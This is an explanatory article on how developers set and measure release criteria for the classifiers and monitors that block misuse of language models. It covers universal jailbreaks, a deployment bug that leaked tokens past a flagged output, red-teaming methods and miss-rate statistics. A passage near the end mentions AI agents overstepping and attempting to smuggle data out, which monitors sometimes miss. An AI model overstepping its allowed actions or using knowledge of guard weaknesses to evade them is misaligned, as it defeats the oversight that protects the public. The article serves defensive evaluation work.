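# Release criteria for the classifiers and monitors that guard deployed AI systems

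## What guards do and the two ways they fail

Companies that build large language models surround them with guards, which are automated systems that block or detect dangerous use, mainly attempts to get help with biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks. A classifier is a guard that labels a request or response as allowed or not, usually in time to block it. A monitor is a guard that reviews conversations or actions, as they happen or afterward, and raises a flag. Developers now release some models to the public only because these guards exist, so the release criteria for guards matter. A release criterion is a condition, set in advance, that a guard should meet before anyone relies on it.

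A guard can fail by letting a harmful request through, which is a miss, or by flagging a harmless one, which is a false alarm. It could avoid all misses by blocking every request, or all false alarms by blocking none, but it is hard to keep both low at once against people who are trying to cause misses.

### What stands between a user and a model

The first protection is refusal training, in which developers train the model itself to decline harmful requests. It is weak against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried thousands of automated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from their employer, Anthropic. Refusal training alone stopped 14% of the attempts, and adding classifiers raised this to 95%.

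The main worry was the universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across most harmful requests in a domain. Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise needs detailed, correct help with nearly all of them and cannot easily tell a wrong answer from a right one. A trick that works only occasionally is therefore of limited use to them.

An input classifier scores the request, and an output classifier scores the response while the model is still producing it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to predict, from the part of the response so far, whether the whole would be harmful. The system stops the response once the score passes a threshold. Because a stop is final, the researchers gradually switched during training from scoring each position on its own to using the highest score so far, which matches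 what happens in use.

Scoring the request and the response separately can miss harm that is only apparent when the two are read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found attacks that exploited this weakness and replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the request first, then scores the response in small batches as it is generated, with the request as context.

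Another kind of classifier uses the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes on the way to the next token. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of those numbers and turns it into a harm score. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Training a probe for live use is harder, because the labels apply to whole conversations. A harmful conversation and a harmless one can open with the same innocent paragraph, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of one half throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by giving most weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens, so that a single spike would not cause a conversation to be flagged.

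The last layer reviews stored conversations, so it can't prevent the first harmful answer, but it can detect patterns that no single exchange contains. For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests and partly to find false alarms.

### How a written constitution becomes a classifier

A classifier needs many labelled examples of harmful and harmless conversations. Sharma and colleagues generated theirs starting from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content to block and to allow. Their list for chemical weapons blocks content about acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production, but allows content about common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post for general readers, gives the example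 of allowing recipes for mustard but blocking recipes for mustard gas.

The team prompted a language model with no harmlessness training to write requests in every category on the list, and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filtered out cases where the first had refused by accident. The team expanded the remaining data by translating it, paraphrasing it and rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model devise new attacks from descriptions of old ones. They added harmless requests from contractors to reduce false alarms. Then they trained existing Claude models further on the whole collection, a step called fine-tuning.

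The permitted half of the list matters as much as the forbidden half, because it teaches the classifier to distinguish harmless requests, such as chemistry homework, from forbidden ones. Developers can quickly adapt the method to a new danger by editing the list and generating new examples. But the examples are synthetic, and Cunningham and colleagues name data closer to real traffic as one likely way to improve the classifiers.

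### One request through a two-stage guard

Running a strong classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues built their final system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, in two stages. Suppose a student asks that model why certain cleaning products should never be mixed.

1. Claude begins to answer, and the probe scores its activations as each token appears. For most questions the score stays low, the answer goes out and nothing else happens.
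2. This question involves toxic gas, and the probe's score crosses its threshold. The student notices nothing, because crossing this threshold only sends the exchange on to the next stage.
3. A stronger classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the request and the response together.
4. The system combines the two raw scores: 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the total passes the final threshold, the answer stops. Otherwise it continues.

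Suppose the probe gives a student's safety question a score of +2, which suggests harm, and the classifier, which uses the full context, gives it −3. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the total is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. If the final threshold is zero, the student gets an answer.

In its plain-language account of the system, Anthropic compares the second step to passing a request up to a manager. The first stage can be oversensitive because its false alarms use computing time but don't bother anyone. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the first-stage probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, while the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries.

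The stronger classifier scores only the exchanges that the probe escalates, so the system can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe misses. If the probe escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the second stage catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. The team therefore set the first threshold in an earlier two-stage version low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses.

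Combining the scores helps because the probe and the external classifier tend to make mistakes on different conversations, more so than two external classifiers do. The team chose the weights for these comparisons on the same test data they used to report the benefit, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

Other developers divide the work differently. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's first stage as a fast topic classifier that checks whether the content is related to biology. The next stage assesses whether it is harmful.

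### Counting the errors

The table shows how an imaginary guard handles 100,000 requests. The counts are invented to illustrate the imbalance between harmful and harmless requests.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All requests | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

- **Recall** is the share of harmful cases that the guard catches: 90 of 100, or 90%.
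- **Miss rate**, or false-negative rate, is the remainder: 10%.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that the guard wrongly flags: 999 of 99,900, or 1%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful: 90 of 1,089, or about 8%.
- **Base rate** is how common harmful cases are in the traffic: 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%.

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, about eleven of every twelve requests flagged by a guard with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate are harmless. Precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, depends on the base rate. It equals *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *r* is recall, *f* is the false-positive rate and *b* is the base rate. When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so precision is low. In a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the same guard flags 900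 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 99%. Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is misleading here because the guard in the table scores just under 99%, while a guard that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

Published figures don't always fit these definitions neatly. Cunningham and colleagues report the 0.05% figure from December 2025 as a share of all queries, whereas Anthropic's post gives it as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates are close if harmful queries are very rare. Only the share of all queries can be computed without first deciding which queries were harmless.

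That decision is partly a matter of policy. A developer may block some probably harmless requests on purpose so that fewer harmful ones slip through, a practice known as a safety margin. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released that September, Anthropic counts as false positives only uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", which excludes benign or borderline requests inside the margin. A security engineer whose legitimate work falls in the margin would probably still call the block a false alarm, so a reader comparing two developers' false-positive rates needs to know how each one counted.

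### One model, two releases

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, only to a group of cyberdefenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. It said it hoped to offer such capabilities to everyone once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. The two models differ in their safeguards but have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair.

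Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the building of frontier AI models, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. A flagged request usually goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that lacks the reasoning ability to complete the riskiest requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Sending a request to a less capable model instead of refusing it is called a fallback. It makes a false alarm less disruptive because the user still gets an answer, and Anthropic relied on this at launch when it sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus.

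The cyber guard has the same two-stage design as Constitutional Classifiers++ but different training data. Anthropic started from real violations, varied them to resemble the jailbreaks it feared most, and added attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these tasks make large-scale abuse possible.

ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, shows how much depends on this guard. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 of 16 milestones and Opus 4.8 reached 5.56. Fable 5's guard flagged 407 of 410 runs, though only after 27 turns on average. A Fable user who attempts such an attack gets roughly Opus's capability when the guard works, but has the stronger model when it misses, with refusal training as the main remaining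 safeguard.

Anthropic has kept the arrangement since. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also share identical weights. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) again describes one underlying model and says the cybersecurity and biology safeguards make it possible to offer Fable to all users.

### Accurate, robust and properly installed

A guard's accuracy on ordinary traffic, its resistance to attack and its performance as installed in the live product are separate properties. Anthropic's classifiers have at various times done well on one and badly on another.

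No participant in a bug bounty found a universal jailbreak for the 2025 prototype, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so no company could have put it in a product. A later version with separate input and output classifiers refused very little, but red-teamers then found universal jailbreaks for it. Its good performance on everyday requests had not revealed this weakness, because everyday users don't write like attackers.

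The installation failure is the easiest to overlook. During the 2025 bug bounty, one report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that the output classifier had flagged the harmful text correctly, but an error in the surrounding software had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error, and the team concluded that red-teamers should attack the deployment as well as the classifier.

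A guard may also need to be checked in each product that uses it, because its response to a flagged request can differ. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request to Fable 5 falls back to Opus automatically, and the user is notified. In the main developer interface, the system blocks the request unless the developer has set up fallback. The December 2025 trial was a shadow deployment, which scores live traffic without acting on it. This is a sound way to learn how often a guard would fire on ordinary users, but it cannot show whether the output stops when the guard fires.

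## How developers and governments state what a guard must achieve

Company policies usually start with a prohibition, such as a rule against using the model for malicious cyberattacks. Developers can't test a guard against a prohibition alone, so to set a release criterion they have to decide who the attacker is, what help that person must not get, how much effort a bypass should require, and what evidence would show that it requires that much.

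The difficulty of the test depends on which attackers a guard must stop and what it must keep from them. A guard that stops a lone amateur may do little against a well-funded criminal group, and the two may want different things from the model. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), for example, Anthropic explained that it wanted its safeguards to deny the long, repeated guidance that someone with a basic science education would need to make a weapon. It did not intend them to block single, commonly available facts, such as the formula of a nerve agent.

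### The UK institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) describes a general procedure for making these decisions. The institute is a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, and it recommends that developers work in this order:

1. State the requirement. "Users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from being able to carry out cyberattacks with the model". The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes.
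2. List the safeguards. Some stop a person who has access to the system from getting harmful help, some keep that person out altogether, and others keep the rest working over time.
3. Gather evidence, for example from red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of it or assess what the developer collected.
4. Plan regular retests, because new jailbreaks will appear.
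5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why. The institute sees value in showing this justification to relevant outsiders and publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

A developer that follows the procedure has to show its reasoning, but it still chooses its own pass mark. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses this gap by considering which measurements to use and what thresholds to set on them for a given level of risk. Its answer is an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

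### From red-team hours to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine a developer whose assistant could give real help with a large-scale attack if it had no safeguards. The developer can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous, so it has to argue that the safeguards keep the expected harm the assistant adds below some amount *T*, measured for instance in deaths per year. The assumed attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

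Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to harm. Red-teamers then try to get the guarded assistant to answer them, in any order and wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unguarded model would give). The developer plots how many requests each red-teamer has had fulfilled against the hours spent getting past the safeguards.

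Account bans would spoil this measurement, because red-teamers would spend their time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. The developer therefore leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty. A separate team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks.

In some cases the hours alone settle the matter. If getting past the guard takes longer than the assistant's answers would save, an attacker gains nothing by using it. For less obvious cases, Clymer and colleagues propose an "uplift model" that converts hours into expected harm. The yearly risk in any situation is

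*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who invests time *t*. The integral averages that chance over people who give up early and people who persist.

The developer calculates this risk with no AI assistant available (*R*₀) and again with the guarded assistant (*R*₂). The difference, *U* = *R*₂ − *R*₀, is the harm the assistant adds, and the developer may release the assistant only if *U* is below *T*.

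Threat experts estimate *p*₀, the success curve without AI, and tests of the model's dangerous capabilities help them estimate *p*₁, the curve for an unguarded assistant. The red-team results then give *p*₂, the curve for the guarded one:

*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

Here *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number an attacker would make per week without a guard, and *E*(*r*) is the time it takes to get *r* requests past the guard. An attacker with *r* answers has the same chance of success with or without the guard, but the guard adds *E*(*r*) to the time needed to get them.

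### The model with illustrative numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose five people a year attempt an attack, and each success would kill 100 people. Half of the attackers stop after 8 weeks and half after 24, so the average is 16 weeks. Each week of work adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success without AI, and 0.4 points with an unguarded assistant.

An attacker who makes 20 requests in a 40-hour week spends two hours on each. If the red team needs another six hours to get each request past the guard, the attacker needs eight hours per request. That is four times as long, so each week now adds only 0.1 points. The table gives the results for this guard, a weaker one and a stronger one.

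| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected deaths per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No assistant | 0.8% | 4 | – |
| Assistant without a guard | 6.4% | 32 | 28 |
| Guard that costs 2 hours per request | 3.2% | 16 | 12 |
| Guard that costs 6 hours per request | 1.6% | 8 | 4 |
| Guard that costs 14 hours per request | 0.8% | 4 | 0 |

If the developer has set *T* at five added deaths per year, the six-hour guard passes and the two-hour guard fails. The developer can also work backwards from *T* to find the shortest delay that passes. Four deaths are expected anyway, so the total may not exceed nine, which allows an average success rate of 1.8%. The guard must therefore make the work about 3.6 times slower, which takes about 5.1 extra hours per request.

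A guard must keep meeting its standard after launch, because far more people will try to get past it once it is public. Clymer and colleagues have their hypothetical developer keep testing after release and correct any dangerous deployment within a month, by improving the safeguards or restricting access. To see whether a month is fast enough, they simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers need time to use the model's help. A month would be too slow for an attack that takes only days to prepare, and they leave that problem unsolved.

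They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and concede that some of its assumptions are false, such as that attempts are independent of each other and that AI affects risk only by changing how long the work takes. Developers can compensate by choosing pessimistic values, but if the values are too pessimistic, the model will raise constant false alarms about acceptable products. The hours come from an experiment, but most of the other inputs are informed guesses. Much of the supporting evidence in the finished safety case is "expert assessment", in which experts vouch for the set of requests, the model's parameters and the claim that its assumptions are cautious.

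### Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time, Anthropic could release a model with that ability only with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), so it had to decide whether its guard was good enough.

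The deployment half of ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the ability, and set seven criteria for this. Anthropic had to map the threats, defend in layers, and show through red-teaming that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. It also had to fix failures promptly, specify in advance what evidence would show that risk was acceptable, and find equivalent controls for trusted users with reduced safeguards and for models running on other companies' platforms.

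None of these criteria includes a number. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the company saw no sound basis for a precise target because nobody has solid real-world statistics on people making such weapons with AI. Anthropic decided instead to put "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm. When it wrote the policy, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and it wanted to end that.

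The attacker that the guard must stop needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. The main evidence of how much effort this takes came from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight, and each of them needed an estimated 33 hours or more. The challenge tested an earlier guard, however. Anthropic released smaller classifiers that it had tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so it acknowledged that they might be easier to beat.

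Anthropic's argument that its safeguards are sufficient depends mostly on a forecast that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most one day in every 5 to 10. It reasoned that such jailbreaks are hard to find and usually make the model's answers worse. It also expected to learn of new ones through its bug bounty and contractors who watch public forums and black markets, and to fix many of them within 1 to 10 days.

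Those figures imply a limit that Anthropic did not state. For the forecast to hold, a new public jailbreak can appear at most once every 25 to 50 days if a typical fix takes five days, or once every 5 to 10 days if it takes one. The argument therefore depends as much on how quickly jailbreaks are fixed as on how hard the guard is to attack.

The forecast is also less reassuring if attackers can save up their questions. Over a 12-week project, one day in five is about 17 days of open access, and someone could try to get a complete plan on one of those days and carry it out without the model. Anthropic considered this possibility and said it had no confident view of how likely it was. It thought people would benefit much more from ongoing advice, since problems would come up as they worked, and it left short bursts of help out of its main analysis.

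Anthropic also considered attackers who find or buy a secret jailbreak, exploit a trusted customer's exemption or steal the model, and judged all three unlikely. A secret jailbreak, for instance, would help only if the attacker had it well before bounty hunters or anyone who posts jailbreaks online found it.

The case is weakest on the evidence Anthropic was supposed to specify in advance. Anthropic listed what it would watch, including public jailbreaks, leaked credentials and signs that jailbreaks were worth more than its bounty paid. If it found a "meaningful change", its Responsible Scaling Officer had 30 days to investigate and act. But it set no trigger value for any item on the list, although its own forecast of one day in five was an obvious candidate.

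### What companies require now

Anthropic has since replaced that policy with a third version, announced in February (Anthropic, 2026), which it describes in its version history as a comprehensive rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, along with Risk Reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

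A developer can set a target without an absolute number. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all of the company's bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic declared the goal met in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The goal measures how well the method finds jailbreaks, so a guard could still do badly against it.

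In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical capability, it must do the same during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

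OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The blog ailabwatch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI still had not said how much assurance its safeguards should provide, and had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

That response became urgent in 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking abilities made it the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, requires the company's safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing attacks on unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, or from carrying out complete attacks on well-protected targets. The safeguards must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes without authorization.

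These requirements are much more specific than "sufficiently minimize", because they specify the attacker's goal and cover the model's own behaviour. But OpenAI did not say how often a safeguard could fail and still count as robust. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and then concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release. By then OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

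Google DeepMind's approach resembles the UK example. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case. If a model performs badly on tasks that stand in for a dangerous ability, the developer can argue that it is too weak to cause severe harm. Once the model has the ability, the developer has to show that safeguards keep the risk of misuse "tolerably low". Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 was also qualitative. Meta would hold back a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophe until the company had reduced the risk to a moderate level.

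xAI did set a number. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, the company made it a condition of deployment that a system answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries.

### What governments ask for

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) is a draft of voluntary guidelines. It advises developers to gather evidence that safeguards work before relying on them, and to change or delay a release if they can't manage the remaining risk. The main text has no numeric pass mark. Each developer judges the remaining risk against its own tolerance and records the basis for its decision.

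The draft is more demanding about the test. A red team should have a goal fixed in advance and at least as much information as a real attacker. If the team works on a harmless substitute task, that task should be no harder than the real one. If the team has less time or skill than a real attacker would, the developer should make its job easier to compensate.

The institute also suggests a "margin of safety", a buffer between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk it anticipates in real use. The term here does not refer to blocking borderline requests. Attackers will keep learning after release, so a guard that barely passes may soon fail. The institute recommends a larger buffer for more severe or less certain risks.

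The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is similar in this respect. Companies that sign it agree to use safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, and to account for the possibility that attackers get around them. They define their own criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May explaining how its practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI.

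The table compares the standards with the most detailed rules on safeguards.

| Standard | Is there a number? | Who decides? | What is published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK example safety case | Yes, a limit *T* on added expected harm | The developer | The justification, possibly redacted |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (2025) | No pass mark, only a forecast of how often jailbreaks will be available | Anthropic, with a review by its Responsible Scaling Officer | A redacted safeguards report |
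| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Risk Reports quantify overall risk | Anthropic, though its trust can request an outside review | Risk Reports and a safety roadmap |
| OpenAI | No, risk must be "sufficiently minimized" | Management, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The framework, posts and system cards |
| U.S. draft guidelines | No, each developer applies its own risk tolerance | The developer | Regular transparency reports |

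### Fixed numbers or an overall judgement

The best argument for a fixed number is that it commits a developer before the results are in. By the time testing ends, the company has spent heavily on the model, and competitors may release theirs first. The company can then interpret a phrase like "sufficiently minimized" to fit whatever the guard achieved, and outsiders cannot show that it did so. With a published number, anyone who sees the test result can tell whether the guard passed.

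The commitment lasts only until the developer changes the number. Anthropic issued eight versions of its scaling policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for two dangerous capabilities. Each change may have been an improvement, but a company is not firmly bound by rules it can rewrite itself.

A numerical limit can also give less protection than it appears to. Suppose an attacker needs 40 answers from a system that meets xAI's limit by answering just under 1 in 20 restricted queries. If the system always answers the same few queries and refuses the rest, the attacker gets about two of the 40. If each attempt instead has an independent 5% chance of success and nobody bans the account, the attacker can get all 40 in about 800 attempts, which a simple program could make in an afternoon. The measured rate also depends on whether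 the testers asked plainly or used the best available jailbreaks. A limit like this needs to specify the set of queries, the kind of attack and how retries are treated.

Anthropic's objection to numbers is more basic, because it concerns the risk itself. If nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack, a pass mark calculated from expected deaths depends on a guess. In the invented example, if 50 people a year make an attempt instead of five, the pass mark rises from 5.1 hours per request to 12.2, although the guard and the model are unchanged.

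This is a strong argument against calculating the pass mark from a death toll, but a weaker one against setting a number of hours. In the same example, a guard that delays an attacker by 14 hours per request cancels the assistant's entire benefit, so a developer could set the pass mark there without estimating how many attackers there are or how much damage they would do. It would still need to estimate how much time the unguarded assistant saves, which it can do by comparing people who work with and without the model. It could then treat the number of hours as a minimum and use judgement only to raise it.

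However, hours per request is a poor measure for some threats. An AI agent might carry out most of a cyberattack in one session, so an attacker might need to get past the guard only once. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, or when there are too many routes to harm for any test set to cover. For the second problem, they suggest testing tasks that are unusually easy or unusually close to legitimate work, such as the most innocuous-looking steps in writing malware. If skilled red-teamers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest.

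## Measuring how much a guard misses

A limit such as xAI's 1 in 20 is useful only if someone can measure how often the guard fails. The hard part is getting a suitable set of harmful requests. Real attempts to build a weapon with an AI model are rare, developers don't hear about all of them, and many borderline conversations are ambiguous. Testers therefore assemble their own set, and a published miss rate is the guard's miss rate on that set.

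### Where the harmful cases come from

Experts can write the test cases by hand, as in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. These test cases get the science right, but they take a long time to write, and a virologist may phrase a question in a way that the novice in the threat model never would.

A language model can quickly write thousands of test cases, including ones about dangers that no user has yet raised. Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. It based the prompts on a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, which the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) drew up as part of a year spent red-teaming Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

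Test examples taken from live traffic contain real users' wording. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test set that combines borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from the company's products with conversations its investigators particularly want the monitors to catch. OpenAI added synthetic examples of behaviour it had not seen in production. OpenAI employees and specialists in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples.

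A set of live cases can include only the harmful conversations the developer has found, usually because a guard or an investigator noticed something, so it leaves out the ones everyone missed. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. If doctors give the definitive examination only to patients who test positive, they never learn how many sick people the test missed.

A test set can also make a guard look worse than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the monitor for biological threats had a recall of 83.8% on a set that included borderline cases and jailbreaks an earlier version had missed. Because the set included these cases, the 16.2% that the monitor missed is not an estimate of how much it misses in everyday use.

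People also have to label which cases are harmful, and their mistakes matter more as guards improve. If a guard misses 5 of 1,000 harmful requests and correctly allows ten harmless ones that labellers marked as harmful, its measured misses triple to 15. The opposite mistake, labelling a harmful request harmless, is harder to notice. Labellers tend to make it when a request looks innocent, and a guard is likely to miss those requests too, so each mistake probably removes a miss from the count.

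A fair check of the labels covers a random sample of all of them, ideally reviewed by experts who don't know what the guard decided. Rechecking only the cases that the guard seems to have missed corrects the labelling errors that count against the guard but leaves the errors in its favour.

### Why familiar cases flatter a guard

A classifier trained on synthetic data learns to recognise the danger, but it also learns patterns typical of the model that wrote the data, such as phrasings it uses often. If the same model writes the test cases, those patterns raise the classifier's score, even though real attackers don't write that way.

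Anthropic reports that its nuclear classifier caught almost 95% of harmful synthetic exchanges and flagged none of the harmless ones. The NNSA's list shaped both the training and the test prompts, so this is good evidence that the classifier learned the list, but weaker evidence that it would catch an attacker who asks for something the list leaves out.

When developers set aside a random fifth of their data for testing, versions of one request can end up in both the training set and the test set, because they multiply their examples by paraphrasing and translating them. A stricter test holds back a whole topic, a whole family of attacks, or everything one generator wrote. OpenAI held back a generator when it tested how well GPT-6 Astra refuses jailbreaks without any guard. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an attacker model that had supplied no training data wrote half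 the prompts in each test.

Those tests also show how the choice of cases can distort a comparison. OpenAI told the attacker models to write prompts that would beat its past models, and the past models predictably scored lower than Astra. OpenAI warns that their scores don't represent performance on real traffic. The same caution applies when a developer collects the old guard's failures and reports that the new guard catches most of them.

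Anthropic's figures for a two-stage guard that checks AI agents' actions suggest how much higher miss rates can be on real cases than on synthetic ones. The guard missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, but 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Part of the difference may come from the type of behaviour tested, since an overeager agent can look much like a helpful one. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overstepping could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%, but even 9% is above the synthetic result.

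A guard's miss rate looks lowest when the guard is tested on cases its developer has already fixed. OpenAI's automated search found a universal jailbreak that let GPT-5.6 complete 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, despite the safeguards. After OpenAI added protections, the figure for that jailbreak fell to zero. This showed that the fix worked, but not that the guard's miss rate was near zero. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had found other jailbreaks, expected further red-teaming to find more like them.

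A developer can protect itself by keeping a sealed set of cases that nobody uses to train the guard, choose its threshold or repair it. If the results lead to a change in the guard, the developer needs a new set.

### What a clean result proves

If a guard's true miss rate is *p*, its chance of catching all of *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a guard catches 300 harmful cases out of 300, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below 1%.

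The bound rises quickly if the guard misses even a few cases.

| Misses observed | Upper bound with 300 cases | Upper bound with 3,000 cases |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 0.56% |

A developer whose release criterion is a miss rate below 1% should compare the upper bound on the guard's miss rate with that limit. One miss in 300 cases is an observed rate of only 0.33%, but the true rate could be as high as 1.6%, so this result does not establish that the guard meets the criterion. A small test can also fail a good guard. A guard with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 300 cases, so its developer would do better to plan a larger test that allows a few misses.

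For higher miss rates, the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. OpenAI gives a recall of 94.8% for GPT-5.6's biology monitors. With 100 cases, the margin would be about 4.4 percentage points either way, and with 1,000 it would be about 1.4. The system card doesn't give the number of cases beside the result, so a reader can't tell which margin is closer to the real one.

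All these formulas assume that the cases are independent. If a tester makes 300 requests by rewording 30 originals, the 300 may provide little more evidence than 30 independent cases would. Finding no misses in 30 cases supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 10%.

Claude Fable 5's cyber guard flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs, but those runs may not be independent. OpenAI describes the benchmark as containing 41 browser flaws, so the runs presumably include about ten attempts at each. If all 410 were independent, three misses would put the miss rate below about 1.9%. But if the guard treats attempts at the same flaw much alike, the evidence is closer to that from 41 independent runs, and even zero misses in 41 would only put the miss rate below about 7%.

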